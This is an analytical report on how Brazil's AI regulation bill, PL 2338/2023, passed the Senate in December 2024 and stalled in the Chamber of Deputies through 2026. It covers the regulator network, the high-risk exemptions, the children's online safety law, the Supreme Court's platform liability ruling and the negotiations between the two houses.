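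This was risky because the Chamber had not yet passed PL 2628, the children's safety bill. After the vote, PL 2628's author, Alessandro Vieira, urged the Chamber to overcome its inertia, and Pacheco promised to raise the matter with the Chamber's president. Even if it passed, PL 2628 might protect children in other ways without giving feed users the rights that the AI bill attaches to high-risk systems.

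The episode suggests that the right's resistance to regulating platforms had limits. Damares Alves would have been unlikely to support a provision about disinformation. Costa's Amendment 217, which tried to restore platforms' systems in general, had no comparable conservative support.

### Amin's objection and the new Article 44

Amin objected to how the bill set up the SIA, the network of regulators. He joked that when he saw the acronym, he thought he was witnessing the birth of George Orwell's Big Brother, "naked, toothless and still an atheist". He argued that only the president may propose a law creating new public bodies. The bill came from a senator, so a court might later strike down the part creating the SIA.

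Amin cited Article 84 of the Constitution, which lists the president's powers. Article 61 is the more direct authority because it lets only the president introduce bills that create bodies in the federal administration. The objection was serious because, although the SIA consists largely of existing agencies, the bill gives them new tasks and adds new structures for cooperation.

Gomes conceded the point. The committee's Article 44 had established the SIA directly, but under the new wording the executive "is authorised to establish" it. This satisfied Amin, who had reached the same conclusion in an earlier discussion about a cyber defence agency.

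The new wording probably does not solve the problem. If only the president may propose the system, the president does not need a senator's permission to do so, and the rest of the bill still describes how the system should work. The change also created a risk that companies could acquire duties before the executive had set up the network meant to enforce them. The president later sent Congress a separate bill to establish the system. Marques Junior (2025) proposed that a lawyers' institute study that bill in *Indicacao no 121 2025 Mensagem 1.845 da Presidencia da Republica*.

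Amin and Girão had also tried to reduce the power of the system's coordinator through Amendments 239 and 244, which would have changed its role in economic activities that have no regulator. They argued that the bill concentrated too much power, and Gomes answered that somebody had to cover those activities. Lawyers were still examining the issue a year later. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota tecnica Sistema nacional de governanca e regulacao de IA* (2025) includes the question of how this "residual" role fits with the coordinator's power to set guidelines for other regulators. Gomes had thanked the organisation's director, Bruno Bioni, for helping with his report on the bill.

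### Amin's list of what is not high risk

With the constitutional point settled, Amin asked for something else. The bill listed high-risk uses, and he wanted it to say what was not high-risk as well. Four of the five criteria he read out closely follow Article 6(3) of the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk because of their area of use:

| Amin's criterion | Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act |
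|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | The same |
| It improves the result of a human activity carried out without AI | It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete |
| It detects patterns in decisions, or departures from them | The same, provided it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review |
| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | The same, for assessments in the Act's listed high-risk areas |
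| It produces greater benefits, in size and probability | No equivalent |

Amin did not read out two further safeguards in the European exemption. The exemption applies only if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it never applies to a system that profiles people. Without these safeguards, a program that sorts benefit claimants by personal traits before an official decides their claims might be exempt from the high-risk rules as a "preparatory task".

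The fifth criterion is more troubling. Amin seems to have meant that a system is not high-risk if its benefits outweigh its risks. The maker of a hiring tool could then argue that the tool is not high-risk because it saves so much time. But the bill requires an impact assessment so that the company has to examine such benefits and harms, and this criterion would let the company skip the assessment by assuming that the benefits are greater.

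Gomes told Amin that his staff had noted all the suggestions and would work them into the text. "It is accepted," he said. But the report he had just read out rejected Amin's Amendment 239, which also asked for more criteria on high risk. Gomes may have thought the list was harmless as advice to the government, since Amin had said the executive would be free to adopt the criteria or ignore them.

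When the chair later asked Amin whether he would withdraw his request for a separate vote, Amin said he was still waiting to hear which items Gomes could use. Just before the vote, the chair read out only the new Article 44, and the procedural record of the Senado Federal lists no other change to the committee's text. The changes announced for the vote therefore did not include the criteria, whatever Gomes had promised. A new set of exemptions would also have been far more than the "drafting adjustment" the chair described.

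### The withdrawn requests and the symbolic vote

The Liberal Party had requested a separate vote on Portinho's copyright amendment (No. 229), the Workers' Party on the children's amendment (No. 243), and Amin's party, the Progressistas, on his Amendment 239. Each request would have made senators decide a contested question separately, and they could have sought a roll call.

Gomes had announced at the start that the parties would withdraw all their requests, under the agreement that had moved the vote from 5 December. Portinho asked whether this included everyone, and withdrew the Liberal Party's request when Gomes confirmed that it did. Carvalho withdrew the one on children, and Amin withdrew his once he had a deal on Article 44.

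Each side probably gave up an attack to protect something it valued more. Costa said that having no separate votes would be very good, because everyone on his side considered the copyright guarantee fundamental. He compared creative work to any other raw material a business has to pay for, and asked conservative colleagues whether they wanted to hurt gospel singers and *sertanejo* (Brazilian country) musicians. Brasil de Fato reported that the singers Otto, Paula Fernandes and Marina Sena were among the artists who followed the vote at the Senate. The right avoided a vote on child protection that could have split it.

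Several senators justified the deal by saying that the Chamber could improve the bill and send it back. This was true but somewhat misleading, because the Senate cannot write new text at that stage. Supporters of Costa's labour guarantee and Carvalho's rule on children now depended on the deputies.

With no requests left, Senator Weverton, chairing in Pacheco's place, ended the discussion and called a symbolic vote. He asked those in favour to stay as they were, named Cleitinho, Girão and Hamilton Mourão as voting against, and declared the substitute approved. Nobody offered amendments in the supplementary round, so the text was final. Congresso em Foco reported the same three opponents.

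After Gomes thanked his colleagues and promised to try to win over the "three or four" who disagreed, a fourth opponent, Magno Malta, asked the Senate to record his vote against the bill. He saw merit in it but feared the SIA because, in his experience, Brazil's existing agencies failed to inspect what they were supposed to. Pacheco, back in the chair, agreed to record the vote, so the procedural record lists four dissenters.

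The symbolic vote on the AI bill did not record how many senators were present, or how many of those who stayed as they were had doubts about it. The result therefore cannot be reported accurately as 77 to 4, even though the Senate has 81 members. Only 41 senators had taken part in a roll call on an ambassador earlier in the session.

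## Reactions and the bill's course in the Chamber, December 2024 to December 2026

Some of the support for the bill came before the Senate had a final text, so it does not assess what the Senate approved. Data Privacy Brasil endorsed the version of 28 November, which still listed recommendation algorithms as high-risk. The São Paulo engineers' union (SEESP) also wrote while the bill was in committee. Its *Nota Legislativa relacionada ao PL 2338/2023* mainly praises Gomes for a broadly participatory process that heard experts, business, unions and civil society.

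The artists, for their part, got the copyright chapter they had lobbied for.

Later judgements were more reserved. In November 2025 CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, supported regulating AI but called the bill a starting point that needed improvement. Data Privacy Brasil kept trying to change the text after the Senate vote, and in September 2025 it sent deputies a set of proposals, *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025).

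In May 2026 an opinion piece in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business paper, argued that a law meant to make the rules predictable could make them less predictable if deputies left it unchanged. This concern has some merit, since the bill leaves much of the detail to regulators and lets them add high-risk uses. But a law that fixed every detail in 2024 would have become outdated. The same piece described the Senate's approval as unanimous, although four senators had recorded their opposition.

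The Lula government had fought for parts of the bill in the Senate. It responded to the bill's passage there mostly through action, sending Congress a second bill a year later to set up the regulators that the first one needs.

### The special committee

Senators had told each other that the Chamber could improve the bill and send it back. The bill reached the deputies on 17 March 2025, more than three months after the Senate vote. In between, Congress had its summer recess and both houses elected new presidents. Davi Alcolumbre replaced Pacheco, the bill's author, as president of the Senate, so Pacheco no longer controlled the agenda of the house that would have to consider any changes. Hugo Motta, of the Republicans party, became president of the Chamber.

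Motta ordered a special committee on 4 April (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). The Chamber uses such a committee when a bill would otherwise pass through several permanent ones. This saves time but leaves most of the negotiation to one rapporteur. Luísa Canziani chaired the committee, and the rapporteur was Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas, Esperidião Amin's party.

The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), which the committee received on 27 May, set aside June to September for hearings, with the report and the committee's debate and vote to follow. The first theme was the definition of an AI system and the available models of regulation, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The Senate had spent two years on those questions, so the deputies were reopening the bill's basic design.

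The committee held twelve hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Its report analyses what outside speakers said from the second hearing onwards.

At the eleventh hearing, deputies heard about the state's own use of AI, which the Senate's floor debate had barely touched. A summary by consultants of the Câmara dos Deputados records that 42 federal bodies were using AI, with 117 systems in operation, but that only eight had set guidelines. The speaker cited the differences between public bodies as an argument for regulation. The argument is a good one because citizens can't switch to another benefits agency as they can to another bank. The figures also mean that the government is one of the larger users the law would bind, which gives it its own reasons to want lighter duties.

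The committee then took the discussion outside Brasília. *Informação Técnica*, by Carneiro and Fernandes, summarises a seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November 2025, which Deputy Luizianne Lins opened by explaining how bills move through the Chamber. The period planned for hearings had ended almost two months earlier, and Ribeiro had not yet presented a report.

### The executive's bill on the SIA

Amin had warned the Senate that only the president may propose new federal bodies. The executive came to agree with him in December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* dates the introduction of the president's bill, PL 6237/2025, to 8 December. In *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress*, Baumert (2025) described it as a sweeping proposal to coordinate policy, oversight and development across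 government and industry.

CGI.br explains more precisely that PL 6237 complements PL 2338, and that the government presented PL 6237 to avoid a "defect of initiative", the legal name for Amin's problem. The president could not have solved that problem by signing the Senate's bill, because the Supreme Court has held that a president's signature does not validate a law that the wrong person proposed.

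The first article of the president's bill, which Marques Junior attached to his proposal for a study, directly establishes the SIA, whereas the Senate's Article 44 only authorises the executive to do so. The system is meant to coordinate strategy and the powers to make rules, inspect and punish, so that public bodies work in harmony. The president also added "development" to the system's name and, as Digital Policy Alert notes, created a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence within it. The executive evidently wants the SIA to promote AI as well as police it, which could make the system more popular with industry but also slower to fine it.

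This answers Amin's objection if Congress passes the president's bill, PL 6237. Without it, PL 2338 would leave the SIA open to the same challenge. If Congress passes only PL 6237, Brazil would have a network of AI regulators but no list of high-risk uses for them to supervise.

Keeping the two bills separate and voting on them together looks safer than merging them. Deputies might want to merge them because both are in the Chamber and a single bill would be simpler to negotiate, but the defect could return if the articles creating public bodies ended up in a law proposed by a senator.

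Neither bill removes the need to determine who has final authority when regulators disagree. Data Privacy Brasil commissioned a legal opinion on the question from law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma. In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, Palma (2025) interprets the Senate's text as giving the coordinator two main jobs besides its residual role: writing general rules that set a minimum standard for everyone, and supporting cooperation among the agencies.

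On Palma's reading, if the coordinator required every high-risk system to keep records of its decisions, the health regulator could decide what those records should contain for software that analyzes mammograms, but it couldn't excuse the manufacturer from keeping them. This reading is sensible and makes the coordinator less of the "superagency" that Girão had feared, but it would leave room for disputes over where a general rule ends and a sector rule begins.

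### The children's law

In December 2024 senators gave up an amendment protecting children from AI, partly because a separate bill, PL 2628/2022, was pending in the Chamber. That bill's passage was not assured, but it passed within nine months.

A video that the YouTuber Felca published in August 2025 moved the deputies to act. It exposed people who profit from sexualised content featuring children and described how platforms' algorithms help spread that content. Millions watched it. The Chamber passed PL 2628 on 20 August, the Senate approved the Chamber's changes a week later, and Lula signed it on 17 September as Law 15.211, usually called the *ECA Digital*, after the statute on children's rights. The law came into force in March 2026.

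The law covers digital services aimed at children or likely to attract them, which is close to the wording Rogério Carvalho had wanted in the AI bill. Companies must link the accounts of users under 16 to a parent or guardian, and where content is unsuitable for minors, they must check ages by a more reliable method than a tick-box. They must not profile children to target advertising, and they must manage the risks their features pose to children's health and safety.

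Rules that apply directly to feeds require services, by default, to limit features that prolong use, such as autoplay, and to offer control over personalised recommendations, including a way to switch them off. For a child who watches short videos late into the night, switching recommendations off is probably more useful than a right to contest each one. The AI bill would have given that right if the Senate had kept feeds on the high-risk list.

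So Damares Alves was largely right to expect the other bill to be enough. The law does less for adults, though, and its duties on risk are narrower than an algorithmic impact assessment. The government chose ANPD to enforce the law and converted the authority into a regulatory agency. If the AI bill passes, it will also coordinate the SIA.

Parties that had resisted provisions on information integrity let this law on children's feeds pass, partly because an off switch was hard to describe as censorship.

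### The Supreme Court and recommended content

Marcos Rogério had wanted elected politicians, not judges or regulators, to make the rules for online speech. On 26 June 2025, without waiting for Congress to act, the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet was partly unconstitutional. That article had generally made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them.

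In December 2024, Justice Dias Toffoli proposed making platforms liable, without proof of fault, for illegal content they recommend, whether or not anyone paid to promote it. The Court's final position ruled out liability without fault. It presumes that a platform is liable when illegal content is a paid advertisement, is boosted for payment or is spread by bot networks, but it does not extend that presumption to ordinary recommendations.

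For the company that runs a short-video feed, the results of the ruling and the children's law are roughly these:

| Situation | Position under Brazilian law |
|---|---|
| Someone pays the company to promote an illegal clip | The company is presumed liable unless it shows that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
| The feed recommends the same clip without payment | The company is generally liable if it ignores a notice, but cases of defamation and similar offences still need a court order |
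| The gravest illegal content, such as child sexual abuse or incitement to terrorism, circulates on a massive scale | The company is liable if it failed systemically to prevent or remove it |
| The feed serves children | The company must limit features that prolong use and offer a way to turn off personalised recommendations |
| The feed shows an adult lawful but harmful content | Neither the ruling nor the children's law adds a specific duty |

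The last row matters most for the debate about the AI bill. The Court dealt with illegal posts, but a feed can do harm without showing any. An adult with an eating disorder may see hundreds of lawful dieting videos in a week, and no single video would give that person a legal claim. An impact assessment could have made the company look at the pattern of videos it was showing.

The ruling may have made the Senate's deletion less important, since platforms now have a financial reason to examine what they promote. But it is enforced through lawsuits after the harm has occurred, and it doesn't require companies to document beforehand how their feeds work. The court also called on Congress to legislate. Because of Article 77, the subject would still need its own law even if the AI bill passed.

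### Why the Chamber did not vote in 2026

By June 2026 a vote seemed close. *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed AI regulation among the main topics in Congress for the week beginning June 8. On June 9, Motta told reporters that the Chamber would not vote that week because Ribeiro's report was not ready, the Chamber's agenda was blocked, and deputies still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

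The blocked agenda was a temporary problem. The Constitution stops a house of Congress from voting on most other matters when certain urgent presidential proposals have waited there for more than 45 days.

The talks with the Senate make sense because senators may restore their own wording and so could quickly undo months of deputies' work on the copyright chapter. But settling the text with senators first moves the real bargaining out of the committee and away from the public hearings.

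On 17 June Ribeiro said that he did not intend to add tax incentives for data centres to the AI bill. According to *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026), he pointed out that the Chamber had already passed those incentives in a separate bill, Redata, which was waiting in the Senate. He had asked Pacheco to sponsor it there and was appealing to Alcolumbre for a vote. Nobody announced a trade, but each house now held a bill that mattered to the other, and Ribeiro was asking the Senate to vote on Redata when he also needed its agreement on AI.

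The incentives would have attracted support from investors who otherwise had little reason to like the bill. Leaving the incentives out keeps the bill focused on rights and duties and lets deputies avoid a second argument about tax.

In July the leaders gave up on a vote before the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) warned that companies faced both a regulatory vacuum and strict, immediate demands from the Superior Electoral Court, which sets the rules for AI in campaigns. "Vacuum" is too strong, since the data protection law, the Consumer Defence Code and the new children's law all apply to AI systems. But a start-up deciding whether to build a hiring tool can fairly complain that companies lack a single set of duties that depend on risk.

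Ribeiro had still not presented his report on 3 August, when the Council for Social Communication, an advisory body of Congress, held a hearing on journalism and copyright. The council's president, Patrícia Blanco, said it was waiting for the report. The election campaign so began without a Chamber text to compare with the Senate's on recommendation algorithms, copyright, high-risk duties or the SIA.

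Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reports that specialists and government representatives at the hearing wanted to protect journalism and authors without blocking innovation. Sérgio Branco, a co-founder of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, argued that transparency about training data should be a tool for governing communication, not only a right of copyright holders.

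This would change who the Senate's disclosure rule is for. A newspaper needs to know whether a developer used its articles so that it can ask for payment. A researcher may want to know whether a chatbot that answers questions about Brazilian politics was trained mostly on three large news sites. The Senate's summary of protected works might help the newspaper more than the researcher. Branco also warned against demands that would discourage developers from building models in Brazil.

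Silvana Bahia, a researcher associated with the University of São Paulo, said that AI now mediates knowledge as journalism, education and research used to. If she is right, paying publishers for old articles would solve only part of their problem, because readers who get answers from a chatbot may never visit the newspaper.

### Other bills and the position in December 2026

While the main bill was pending, deputies advanced smaller ones. In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers. It includes transparency duties, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The same committee approved PL 6706/2025, which, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*,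 would amend the Marco Civil to apply data protection rules to the data that AI systems use.

Both bills overlap with PL 2338. If Congress passed all three without aligning them, a bank customer who was refused a loan by an AI system might have a right to human review under two laws with different conditions, which would probably make compliance harder for the bank.

Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the AI bill by 1 October. The Senate's committee had dealt with seven. The rapporteur has to give an opinion on each attached proposal, and their authors have a reason to press for a place in the final text, though deputies need not adopt any of them.

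The bill's position did not change after the elections. On 5 November, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still discussed the bill's stage in the Chamber and the payments it "would require". At the start of December 2026, almost two years after the Senate vote, the bill appeared to be waiting for a vote in the Chamber.

Deputies did finish voting on another technology bill, PL 4675/2025, on 3 December. It creates a unit in the competition authority, Cade, to prepare special obligations for large digital companies. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* lists the amendments they rejected. One, from Adriana Ventura of Novo, would have made the list of possible obligations exhaustive, and another would have given Congress the final decision on which companies the rules cover.

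Senators had argued over a similar question when industry wanted a closed list of high-risk uses. The December vote suggests that a majority of deputies can accept some discretion for regulators, at least in competition policy, though they may be less willing to accept it in rules on what people see and say online.

The Chamber's current term ends on 31 January 2027. Its rules shelve many unfinished bills at that point but exempt those from the Senate or the president, so both PL 2338 and PL 6237 would survive. The special committee would end with the term, and the next president of the Chamber could choose a different rapporteur. In October, voters filled 54 of the Senate's 81 seats, including those held by Pacheco and Gomes. If the Chamber amends the bill in 2027, many of the senators who decide between the two versions may have had no part in the deal of December 2024.
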